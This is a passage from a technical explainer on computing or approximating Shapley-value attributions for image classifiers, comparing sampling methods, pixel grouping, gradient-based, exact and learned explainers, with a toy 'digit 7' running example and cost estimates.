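where T runs over a chosen list of groups, such as all pairs. The Shapley values follow by splitting each group's coefficient equally among its members, as with the bar and the stroke earlier. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimate converges whichever groups are on the list. Because pairing already takes care of groups of two, PolySHAP only improves on paired KernelSHAP once it includes groups of three. The number of such groups grows with the cube of n. In tests with 60 or more features, the surrogate could include only a small fraction of them, and the gains were modest.

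**RegressionMSR** uses decision trees as the surrogate, since there are fast exact algorithms for the Shapley values of trees. Trees alone don't generally converge to the right answer, because the model may not behave like a set of trees. Linearity provides a way to correct this. For any surrogate f,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

The program computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by MSR. MSR is noisy when outputs are large, but here the program applies it only to the surrogate's errors, which are small if the trees fit well. With this correction the estimate converges. It is unbiased only if the program fits the trees on one part of the masks and computes the correction on another. Witter and colleagues do this ten times, holding out a different tenth of the masks each time.

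In the comparison with 40 masks per feature, RegressionMSR's average squared error was 0.014%, about a third of LeverageSHAP's and an eleventh of permutation sampling's. Its trees had an advantage on the four datasets with 30 or more features, because the models being explained were also made of trees. On the four datasets with fewer features, the models were neural networks, and RegressionMSR still beat LeverageSHAP on three, by factors of 2.7 to 31, and lost on the fourth.

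**OddSHAP**, from the same paper as the explanation of pairing, fits only the odd part. Its building blocks are Fourier terms, one for each group T:

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

The term is +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the group's features and −1 if it keeps an odd number. Switching to the complement reverses the sign exactly when T has an odd number of members, so groups of one, three, five and so on make up the odd part, and the program can ignore all others. It works in three steps:

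1. Run the model on random pairs of masks.
2. Fit decision trees to the results and use them to pick out the odd groups that seem to matter most.
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature and one for each selected group, and compute the Shapley values from its coefficients.

By default, the regression has one term for every ten masks. Its estimates converge for any selection of groups, so a poor choice in step 2 makes them less accurate but doesn't cause a permanent error. With fewer than ten masks per feature, there are too few for the regression, and the program returns the Shapley values of the trees, which aren't guaranteed to converge.

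**ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG** choose each mask based on the results so far. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts the output for every mask not yet run and measures the uncertainty of each prediction. The Gaussian process treats masks as similar if they differ in few features, and learns how much each feature matters for the comparison. The method then runs the model on the mask that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Unlike the other rules for choosing masks, this one considers which features a mask keeps as well as how many. The estimates converge if the model always gives the same output for the same mask.

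ShaplEIG could take 23 hours to compute a single explanation using 2,048 masks. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made the method 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy on average, mainly by updating the full surrogate less often and restricting it to the odd part. Across 14 tasks with 14 to 111 features, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 masks, and sometimes needed only half as many masks as OddSHAP. It still took about 15 minutes of extra computing for 8,192 masks on the larger tasks, so it saves time if a model run takes a tenth of a second or more. At a hundredth of a second per run, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner, and the 2,000 runs a second assumed here are 20 times faster than that.

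### How much the rules save in tests

The OddSHAP paper has the broadest comparison. Fumagalli and colleagues explained 30 random predictions on each of eight tasks, using about 100 masks per feature, and measured the mean squared error against exact Shapley values. The table shows the two synthetic tasks with 60 features and the largest task, which uses crime statistics for US communities. The three outputs are on different scales, so errors can only be compared within a column.

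| Method | 60 independent features (× 10⁻⁶) | 60 features in correlated groups (× 10⁻⁶) | 101 features, crime data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 5,521 | 5,521 | 11,126 |
| MSR | 3,500 | 2,100 | 36 |
| SVARM | 2,200 | 970 | 15 |
| Permutation sampling | 130 | 140 | 2.7 |
| Trees without correction | 49 | 290 | 5.3 |
| LeverageSHAP | 26 | 25 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 9.7 | 76 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 1.6 | 6.2 | 0.13 |

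OddSHAP's squared error is 21 to 81 times lower than that of permutation sampling. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of orders, permutation sampling would need roughly 21 to 81 times as many masks to match OddSHAP. LeverageSHAP is equivalent to OddSHAP without the larger groups, so those groups account for the 4- to 16-fold difference in error between the two. A few difficult predictions raise the averages for the crime data, where OddSHAP's average error is 5.8 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. For the median prediction, the error is 3.2 times lower.

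Stratifying reduces MSR's error by 37% to 58%, but SVARM is still much less accurate than permutation sampling. RegressionMSR does worse than LeverageSHAP on the correlated groups, where the trees fit poorly.

These results say little about images with thousands of pixels. The benchmark stops at 101 features, and PolySHAP with groups of three has no entries above 30. Every task with 30 or more features explains a tree model, the kind with few large interactions. (The tests also average each mask over 50 fillings drawn from data, so 5,521 masks mean some 276,000 model runs.)

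OddSHAP's advantage over LeverageSHAP was smaller on the two neural networks in the benchmark. Its error was 2.7 times lower for an image model with 16 patches and 1.7 times lower for a language model with 14 words. RegressionMSR was slightly better than OddSHAP on both. Another method uses a fixed set of masks and assumes that at most four features interact at once. Its error was lower than OddSHAP's on several tree models but 35 to 41 times higher on the two networks.

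ShapleyOG's tests go slightly further, to 111 features. In a separate study with 1,024 features, Rundel and colleagues tested a shortcut that cut one part of the calculation from 12 minutes to 14 seconds.

### What would still be affordable at 10,000 features

The next table gives estimates inferred from published formulas for the amount of computation, not measurements. The estimates are for 10,000 features and a million masks, or 100 per feature, with one model run per mask. At an assumed 2,000 model runs a second, they take about eight minutes. The assumed speed for the regressions and updates is a trillion arithmetic steps a second.

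| Step | Extra cost | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | none | yes |
| Stratifying by bands of sizes | almost none | yes |
| LeverageSHAP's regression | 100 seconds, 0.8 GB | yes |
| 400 more orders for the top 200 features | 80 seconds | yes |
| OddSHAP with 100,000 terms | 83 minutes, 80 GB | on a large machine |
| OddSHAP with 20,000 terms | 3 minutes, 3 GB | yes |
| Gaussian-process updates (ShapleyOG) | over 8 days, 2 TB | no |
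| PolySHAP with all 50 million pairs | nearly 4,000 years, 20 million GB | no |
| PolySHAP with all 167 billion groups of three | 2.6 years of model runs before the regression starts | no |

A million masks are too few for the last two rows, so those rows assume one mask per term, the minimum. The row for pairs is included only for comparison, because pairing masks gives the same scores without fitting pair terms.

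OddSHAP is practical at this size because it leaves out nearly all the larger groups. With 100,000 terms, 10,000 cover single features and 90,000 remain for groups. That is enough for about one in every two million groups of three, so OddSHAP depends heavily on the trees finding the right ones. The paper's default is 100 trees built with the LightGBM library, which limits each tree to 31 leaves by default. Such trees can contain at most 3,000 splits in total, so at least 7,000 of the 10,000 features would not appear in them. A larger image would need many more trees, and it's unclear how well they would pick out the important groups.

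Even when a sampling rule needs far fewer runs, the number still grows with the square of n, the number of features. Suppose the best rules need 20 times fewer runs than plain permutation sampling at 10,000 features, as they did at 101. The 14 hours from the earlier illustration would shrink to 42 minutes, not counting the regression. But the largest input one machine could handle in 12 hours would grow only by a factor of √20, from 9,300 features to about 42,000, which is still fewer than the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224 by 224 image.

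## What is gained and lost by grouping pixels?

Under the assumptions used so far, the computation needed for sampling grows with the square of the number of features, so using fewer features reduces it far more than any of the sampling rules above. This is easy to do with images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing. A program can treat each group of pixels as one feature, keep or hide it as a whole, and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

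### Patches and superpixels

The simplest grouping is a grid. Cutting a 100 by 100 image into patches of 10 by 10 pixels reduces n from 10,000 to 100. In the earlier illustration, a 10% error on an average score took n² model runs, so the number of runs falls from 100 million to 10,000, and the time from 14 hours to five seconds. KernelSHAP's matrix shrinks from 0.8 gigabytes to 80 kilobytes. Exact Shapley values are still impractical to compute, since 100 patches have about 10³⁰ masks, but the slower methods become practical. OddSHAP and ShapleyOG were tested on problems of about this size.

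Grouping pixels reduces computation, and it also allows many pixels to be hidden at once. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that hiding a single pixel is unlikely to change the output much, because the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels.

A grid can cut an object in two or put half of it in a patch with the background. Superpixels are groups of nearby pixels with similar colours, so their borders tend to follow the edges in the image. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, starts with evenly spaced centres and assigns each pixel to the closest centre in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. LIME usually works on superpixels. Like KernelSHAP, it fits an additive surrogate to random masks, but it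 gives more weight to masks that hide little of the image.

Using superpixels means assuming that all pixels in a group have the same effect on the prediction, as *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) states. The resulting map has no detail inside a group. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), LIME computes one score for the superpixel and copies it to every pixel inside.

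### RISE: coarse masks enlarged to image size

RISE is an older method that gets a smooth map from a coarse grid. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave two reasons for not masking pixels independently: tiny changes to pixels can swing a network's output, and there are far too many masks to sample well. Their procedure for a 224 by 224 image is:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with probability ½.
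2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than image size, blending between cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset, so that the cell boundaries move from mask to mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask and run the model.
5. After 4,000 to 8,000 masks, score each pixel by the average output, giving more weight to masks that left the pixel more visible.

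The grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ for separate pixels. The finished map has a value for every pixel, but each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map's smoothness comes largely from the blending and provides little information about fine detail.

Covert and colleagues show that, apart from the blending, a RISE score is the average output when the pixel is visible, which is not a Shapley value. For the first classifier of the 7, the scores are 5 for the bar, 4.5 for the stroke and 2.5 for the smudge, even though the smudge lowers the output every time. A feature with no effect would score 3, the average output over all eight masks.

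*BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) adapts these masks to approximate Shapley values for object detectors. For each patch, the method in effect subtracts the average output when the patch is hidden from the average when it is visible. It repeats this for masks that keep different shares of the image, then divides each patch's score equally among its pixels. With half the features kept on average, the subtraction gives 4, 3 and −1 for the 7, which are the exact Shapley values. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses RISE, with an 8 by 8 grid, as a comparison method that needs no access to a network's internals.

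### Owen values: Shapley values on a tree of regions

With patches or superpixels, someone has to choose the regions before knowing which parts of the image matter. A tree of regions postpones that choice. The whole image is the root, and the program divides a region into smaller ones only where that seems worthwhile.

The scores on such a tree are Owen values, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for games whose players have already formed groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as Shapley values averaged over only the orders in which the members of each group come one after another. If the stroke and the smudge form a group, the two orders with the bar between them are excluded, leaving four of the six. The stroke and the smudge are therefore either both visible or both hidden when the bar is revealed.

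For a tree in which every region divides in two, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the score of pixel i as a recursion. T is the region that contains i, and Q is everything visible outside it:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ divides into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ stays whole}\end{cases}$$

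Here T₁ is the half that contains i, and |T| is the number of pixels in T. The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty. For the first classifier of the 7, it goes as follows:

1. The black image scores 1 and the full image 7, so the whole image gets 6.
2. Divide it into the bar and the rest. The bar alone scores 3 and the rest alone scores 1. The bar adds 2 when the rest is hidden and 6 when it is visible, so it gets 4. The rest adds 0 or 4, so it gets 2.
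3. Divide the rest into stroke and smudge, once with the bar hidden and once with it visible. This takes four more runs and gives the stroke 3 and the smudge −1.

The scores of a region's parts always add up to the region's score, and dividing one region doesn't change the scores of the others. A program can therefore stop dividing regions at any point and still have a consistent set of scores.

### Building the tree

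SHAP's PartitionExplainer halves each rectangle along its longer side, whatever the image shows. ShapBPT builds the tree from the image itself, on the principle that areas of similar colour and compact shape probably have similar Shapley values. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbours with the smallest distance

$$\text{distance} = c^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p}$$

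where a and p are the area and perimeter of the merged region, and c² is the squared range of its colour values, summed over red, green and blue. Doubling the colour range makes a merge four times as costly. The area term holds back large regions, which keeps the tree fairly balanced. A 100 by 100 image takes 9,999 merges, none of which needs a model run.

Starting from the root, ShapBPT then repeatedly divides the region with the largest total score. Each division takes two model runs, and the process stops when it reaches a fixed limit on runs. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead orders regions by their weight in the recursion, which would refine the whole image evenly.) ShapBPT then splits each undivided region's score equally among its pixels.

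The tree works best when an object separates from its background near the root. If the two are almost the same colour, they may merge early and then separate only after many divisions.

O-Shap uses the model's own output to decide what belongs together. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, describe these steps:

1. Find edges with the Canny detector, which looks for sharp changes in brightness, and thicken them until they enclose regions.
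2. Run the model on each region alone, with the rest of the image set to an average value.
3. Merge neighbouring regions whose outputs are similar, and repeat until only the whole image is left. This usually gives four or five levels.
4. Compute Owen values on the resulting tree.

For the 7, the bar alone scores 3, the stroke 2 and the smudge 0. If all three touch, O-Shap merges the bar and the stroke first, as a person probably would.

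Zhou and colleagues want a region that the model recognises as a dog to stay recognisable as a dog at every higher level of the tree. Their proof that O-Shap ensures this assumes that the model's output for a merged region is the average of its outputs for the parts. Networks don't generally behave that way. For example, the bar and stroke average 2.5 separately but score 8 together. An increase like this does no harm, but merging other regions could just as easily bring the score below the average of the parts.

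The saving also depends on every region having few parts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 50 features in two groups, each with five subgroups of five features. By their formula, 4,096 masks are more than enough for any one feature, compared with about 10¹⁵ for a Shapley value. But if a region divides directly into 100 pixels, those pixels again have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### Counting the runs on a 100 by 100 image

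Dividing a region in half takes two runs but leaves four measurements to refine, because each half is measured once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. A full tree with d levels of division therefore takes ⅔(4ᵈ − 1) runs, plus two for the black and full images. Dividing an image down to 10,000 single pixels takes about 74 million runs, or ten hours at 2,000 runs a second. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels, and Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) note the same growth for PartitionExplainer in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. At this size, the tree alone therefore saves little over sampling, although the Owen values it gives have no sampling error.

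The large saving comes from ignoring most branches. Suppose the tree is balanced and at most four regions on any level matter enough to divide. The program divides each of them for every combination of outside regions that the recursion requires.

| Level | Regions divided | Settings for each | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
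| 5 | 4 | 16 | 128 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| 7 | 4 | 64 | 512 |

Including the two starting runs, the total is 1,004, which takes half a second. The smallest regions then have about 78 pixels, slightly fewer than a 10 by 10 patch.

| Method | Model runs | Time | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10,000 pixels | 100 million | 14 hours | Shapley values, 10% error |
| Full tree, 10,000 pixels | 74 million | 10 hours | exact Owen values |
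| Sampling, 100 patches | 10,000 | 5 seconds | Shapley values of patches, 10% error |
| Tree, all 128 regions | 10,924 | 5 seconds | exact Owen values of regions |
| Tree, four branches per level | 1,004 | half a second | exact Owen values, coarse outside the four branches |

The figure in the last row depends on how concentrated the evidence is. With eight relevant regions per level, the number of runs nearly doubles to 1,964. If every region matters, it rises to 10,924, the same as in the row above. Each further level also roughly doubles the number of runs, so following four branches down to single pixels would take between 65,000 and 131,000 runs.

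Teneggi and colleagues' own method, h-Shap, avoids this doubling. It divides a region into quadrants and tries all 16 combinations of them with the rest of the image hidden, so there is only one setting per region. It then continues only into quadrants with positive scores. The cost is at most

$$2^{\gamma}\, k \log_{\gamma} n$$

runs, where γ is the number of parts per division (four here) and k is the number of relevant regions at the end. Four relevant pixels out of 10,000 would take about 425 runs.

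Grouping pixels with h-Shap works if any one relevant part is enough for a positive answer, as when a blood sample counts as infected because it contains one infected cell. All relevant parts then have equal Shapley values, and h-Shap finds them exactly. The assumption fails once the regions are smaller than the object, because the network can't recognise a cell from a small fragment. It also fails if a positive answer requires a bar in one quadrant and a stroke in another. Both quadrants get positive scores at first, but when h-Shap subdivides one, it hides the other, so no part of either quadrant changes the answer.

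### What the groups hide

Changing the regions changes what the scores measure. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) found that the parts of an image that LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the superpixel algorithm.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) shows how grouping pixels can hide a fault in a model. The researchers explained a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Many documents in the dataset carry small identification codes that reveal the type, and earlier research had found that networks rely on them. SLIC tends to merge such a code with the blank paper around it. When the regions were boxes around the text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC regions, the code fell out of the top five in 10 of those 15.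 The comparison somewhat favours the text boxes, because the researchers selected the 15 documents by the text-box result. Even so, someone using only superpixels would probably have missed the shortcut in most of them.

One remedy is to average the maps from several superpixel algorithms, as *PAMI* (2023) does. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging over shifted grids to handle objects that cross a boundary. Each extra grouping needs its own model runs, and averaging can't reveal a code that every algorithm groups with the paper around it.

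Opposing effects can also cancel within a region. If the stroke and smudge share a patch, the patch scores 2, which hides the smudge's −1. If the smudge scored −3 instead, the patch would score 0 and look irrelevant. A tree could separate the two, but a program that divides the highest-scoring regions first would divide this patch last, if at all.

Finally, Owen values generally differ from pixel-level Shapley values. The two agree for the 7 because its features interact only in pairs, and both methods split the joint effect of two features equally. They disagree for the earlier classifier that needs all three pieces, where each piece has a Shapley value of ⅓. Grouping the stroke with the smudge gives the bar ½ and the other two ¼ each, while grouping the bar with the stroke gives the smudge ½. If ten pixels matter only jointly, with nine in the left half of the image and one in the right,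 the pixel on the right gets half the credit and the other nine average an eighteenth each. Such differences are likely to matter for neural networks, because the previous section gave evidence that one image model had substantial interactions of five or more features.

### The case for regions

Defenders of grouping regard Owen values as a different way of dividing credit, not as failed Shapley values. Owen values divide credit between groups first and then among each group's members, so in the three-feature example the bar gets half and the group of stroke and smudge gets the other half. At each division, two regions that make the same difference get the same total, however many pixels they contain. This rule is reasonable if the regions are real objects but arbitrary if they are artifacts of the segmentation.

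Zhou and colleagues argue that the dummy property is wrong for images. A pixel may make no difference while its neighbours are visible, they say, so every pixel in an important region could get zero. But the property assigns zero only to pixels that make no difference whichever other pixels are visible. If that were true of every pixel in a region, uncovering them one by one would never change the output, so the region couldn't matter either. Besides, *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists the same property among those that define the Owen value.

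The more practical argument for grouping is that people can't read 10,000 separate scores. Teneggi and colleagues expect a coarser map to be more informative to a domain expert than exact scores for single pixels, and *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses superpixels because selecting pixels individually can leave scattered fragments. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank four kinds of map for each of four images by how well they helped explain the prediction. The students ranked ShapBPT's maps first most often and said they liked the clear outlines. They ranked the maps from rectangular regions last most often, so they preferred regions that follow objects rather than regions in general. None of the four methods measured pixels one at a time, and the students judged how helpful the maps were, not whether they were correct.

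## Can network structure or a trained explainer replace sampling?

Grouping saves model runs by measuring fewer features. Three other approaches are meant to score the features without running the network on thousands of masked versions of every image. One uses the network's gradients, another uses mathematical structure that makes the average over masks easy to calculate, and a third trains a second network to predict the scores.

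### Gradients along a path

The gradient of the class score measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Standard software computes it for all pixels at once, with a forward pass (an ordinary model run) and a backward pass through the layers. Computing a gradient takes more computation than a model run, but one gradient is enough for any number of pixels.

The gradient at the full image describes only tiny changes to that image. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline x′ to the image x:

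$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

With a black baseline, t = 0.5 is the image at half brightness. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a fixed number of points. For example, *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) uses 256.

To try this on the 7, suppose the first classifier also accepts dimmed pieces. Let b, s and m be the brightness of the bar, stroke and smudge, from 0 to 1, and let the score be

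$$f = 1 + 2b + s - m + 4bs$$

This reproduces the scores for all eight masks. When every piece has brightness t, the score rises with b at a rate of 2 + 4t. That rate averages 4 over the path, which is the bar's Shapley value. The same calculation gives the correct values for the stroke (3) and the smudge (−1).

The results match because the formula is multilinear, meaning that no brightness appears squared or in any other non-linear form. Integrated gradients always gives the Shapley values for such functions. A real network may not respond to dimmed pixels this way. If the last term were 4b²s, the scores for the eight masks would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give the bar 4.67 and the stroke 2.33. The difference comes entirely from partly dimmed bars and strokes, which no mask shows.

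Integrated gradients also has versions of the four properties that single out the Shapley value. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which covers only rules that depend solely on the outputs for the masks. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) describe its scores as Aumann-Shapley values, a version of the Shapley value for games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. They note that it's unclear how well this version suits inputs in which single features matter.

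### From integrated gradients to Shapley values

Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, a method from Schut and colleagues, connects the two kinds of score. It puts the features in a random order and brightens them one group at a time, applying integrated gradients within each group. The step size is the number of features per group, and the final score is the average over all orders.

If the step size is n, all features brighten together, which is integrated gradients. If it is 1, each feature brightens alone, and adding up its gradient along the way simply gives the change in output. The result is then Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with a fixed baseline used in the examples so far. For the version of the 7 with the term 4b²s, the scores are:

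| Step size | Bar | Stroke | Smudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (integrated gradients) | 4.67 | 2.33 | −1 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 2.78 | −1 |
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The bar and stroke get the wrong split only when they brighten in the same step. At step size 2, that happens in a third of all orders, so the error is a third as large. If a program brightens a large image in eight steps, any two pixels share a step in about one order in eight. For features that interact only in pairs, the error is an eighth of integrated gradients' error. The gain may be smaller for larger interactions, since a group of ten pixels is much more likely to have at least two in the same step.

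The sampled version, MMBS, draws random orders and computes one gradient at a random point within each step. An eight-step order therefore takes eight gradients, while permutation sampling takes a model run for every feature. On ResNet50, with each colour value as a separate feature, Schut and colleagues measured 0.23 seconds for an eight-step order and 696 seconds for one order of permutation sampling. They used 1,024 orders per image, which would take about four minutes at 0.23 seconds each.

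More orders remove the random error but not the error from the step size. On a small network for 28 by 28 images, eight or more steps gave maps very close to sampled Shapley values. The same check wasn't practical for 224 by 224 images because it required too much permutation sampling.

### Class activation maps as approximate Shapley values

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called activation maps, each responding to a different kind of pattern. In ResNet50, the last maps for a 224 by 224 image have only 7 by 7 positions. Class activation methods such as GradCAM weight these maps by their importance for the chosen class, add them up, and enlarge the result to image size.

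These methods began as rules of thumb. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, interprets them as approximate Shapley values in which the features are positions on the grid, and hiding a position sets its activations to zero in every map. The approximation replaces the rest of the network with a straight-line extrapolation from the full image. Revealing position j then changes the output by the same amount whatever else is visible, so its Shapley value is

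$$\phi_j \approx \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^c_j}\,A^c_j$$

where A^c_j is the activation of map c at position j. A method called HiResCAM uses this formula. GradCAM first averages each map's gradient over all positions, so in general it agrees with the formula only if the gradient is the same everywhere on the map. This is the case in the last layer before a network averages each map into a single number.

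The straight-line approximation can miscount joint effects. If the three pieces were grid positions and the score were 1 + 2b + s − m + 4bs, the score with all three present would be 7, and the formula would give 6 for b, 5 for s and −1 for m. Like hiding one piece at a time, this counts the joint effect of b and s twice.

Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, also uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient at one position changes with the values at the others. It subtracts half of this effect. This correction takes only one more backward pass. For the 7, it lowers the bar's score from 6 to 4 and the stroke's from 5 to 3, which are the exact scores. But for the classifier that needs all three pieces, it gives each piece 0 instead of ⅓.

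The explanation also depends on which output is used. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map for the cat's logit can also highlight the dog. Using the cat's probability instead subtracts the maps of the competing classes, but its gradients nearly vanish when the network is almost certain. Cai adds the logit and the logarithm of the probability to avoid both problems.

Class activation maps don't converge to Shapley values for pixels under any setting. They explain only the layers after the grid, and each position on the grid combines information from many pixels. The final step also sets negative scores to zero, so the smudge would disappear from the map.

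### DASP: sending averages through the layers

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which Ancona and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces many masked images with a description of their average behaviour. Like stratified sampling, it estimates a feature's average effect at each mask size and takes the mean. For one feature and one size k, it works as follows:

1. Consider all masks that keep k of the other features. Each unit in the network's first layer adds up many weighted inputs, so across these masks its value follows roughly a normal distribution. The mean and variance come from a formula, with no need to draw any masks.
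2. Pass the means and variances through the remaining layers. For common layers there are formulas for how each changes the mean and variance.
3. Read off the mean output, once with the feature visible and once with it hidden. The difference is the feature's estimated average effect at size k.

Using every size takes on the order of n² passes, but Ancona and colleagues found that far fewer sizes gave a useful estimate. With ten sizes, 50,176 pixels would need about a million passes, each requiring roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary run. This would take about 17 minutes at 2,000 ordinary runs a second, but their largest test had only 784 pixels.

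DASP has no sampling error, but its approximations cause an error that more computation can't remove. It treats every value inside the network as normally distributed and independent of the others in its layer. In a convolutional network, neighbouring units take input from overlapping parts of the image, so their values are unlikely to be independent.

### Exact values for special models

The structure of some models makes the average over masks easy to compute exactly. The simplest case is a product game, in which each visible feature multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In a Cox model, which estimates a patient's relative risk of an event such as death, each measurement multiplies the risk in this way.

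Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, write the Shapley value of a feature with factor u_i as a single integral:

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\bigl(1 - t + t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt$$

If each of the other features is visible with probability t, feature j multiplies the output by 1 − t + t·u_j on average. The features appear independently, so the average of the product is the product of these averages. Integrating over t gives each mask size its correct weight.

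For two features with factors 2 and 3, the output is 1 with neither, 2 or 3 with one, and 6 with both. Revealing the first feature adds 1 or 3, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The integral of 1 + 2t from 0 to 1 is also 2.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in t, so a weighted sum of its values at n/2 (rounded up) well-chosen points gives the exact integral. For a Cox model with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues computed all the scores for one patient in about five minutes. Allowing an error of at most one millionth per score reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

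A large number of features is therefore not an obstacle in itself. The method also covers sums of products, which include decision trees and some kernel models. It covers logistic regression if the output being explained is the odds rather than the probability. But a typical convolutional network can't be written as a sum of a manageable number of products.

Tensor networks are more flexible. They represent a multilinear function, which may have 2ⁿ coefficients, as a chain or tree of small linked tables. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) proved that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if the tables form a chain. They also showed how to convert binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, into such chains. The conversion time can grow exponentially with the number of units per layer, so the method is practical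 only for very narrow networks. A later section explains why general networks are hard.

### Exact for a surrogate is not exact for the network

If a model lacks the right structure, a program can fit a surrogate that has it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) introduced TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to the model's outputs around a chosen input. To score one feature, TN-SHAP turns down all the other features by the same amount, evaluates the surrogate with the feature on and off, and repeats this for n different amounts. The results determine a polynomial whose coefficients are the feature's total effects at each mask size. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of those coefficients.

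The resulting scores are exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the original model. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate is within ε of the original model on every mask, each score is within 2ε of the true one. With 50,176 pixels and a total change in output of 1, however, the average score is only 0.00002. To guarantee a score of that size to within 10%, the surrogate would have to be within one millionth of the original model on every mask, and there are too many masks to check. An ε of 0.01 guarantees only that each score is within 0.02 of the true one, a margin a thousand times the average score.

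This bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. But a close fit on sampled masks can't establish that, because the surrogate may fit the other masks poorly. Unlike RegressionMSR, TN-SHAP has no step that corrects for the surrogate's errors.

The computation is also an obstacle, because scoring all n features takes 2n² evaluations of the surrogate, or about five billion for an image of 50,176 pixels. Heidari and colleagues tested at most 100 features. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that recovering the coefficients of such long polynomials can magnify rounding errors.

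### FastSHAP: training a network to explain

A learned explainer is a second neural network that takes an image and outputs its scores in one forward pass. The obvious way to train it would be to show it many images along with their correct Shapley values, but these are too expensive to compute. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to do without them. They train the explainer to minimise

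$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where θ stands for the explainer's weights, x is a random training image, y a random class and S a random mask. The masks come from KernelSHAP's weighting. In effect, the explainer solves KernelSHAP's regression for all training images together, so what it learns from one image can help with similar ones.

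For each image, the exact Shapley values minimise this loss among all scores that add up to the required total. An explainer trained with unlimited data, flawless optimisation and a flexible enough network would therefore output the exact values, but this is guaranteed only for the kinds of images that appear in training.

By default, v is the output of a separate network that Jethani and colleagues first train to imitate the original classifier on masked images. The explainer then learns from this network's output. This avoids running the classifier on images unlike those it was trained on, but it adds another source of error.

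The loss alone doesn't show how accurate the scores are, because it also depends on how strongly the features interact. KernelSHAP's best fit to the first classifier of the 7 is off by 2 on four of the six partial masks, so even a perfect explainer would have an average squared error of 2.67 on this image. For the second classifier, which is additive, a perfect explainer's error would be zero.

Training an explainer takes time upfront but makes each later explanation much faster. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP took about two and a half hours to train and then explained 1,000 images in 2.4 seconds. KernelSHAP took about 65 seconds per image, so FastSHAP was faster overall, including training, for more than about 135 images. Each new or retrained classifier requires training a new explainer.

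The explainer scored a 14 by 14 grid of patches, not individual pixels. A network could output 50,176 pixel scores just as quickly, but it would have to learn them from masks that each provide only one equation about an image.

### Salvage

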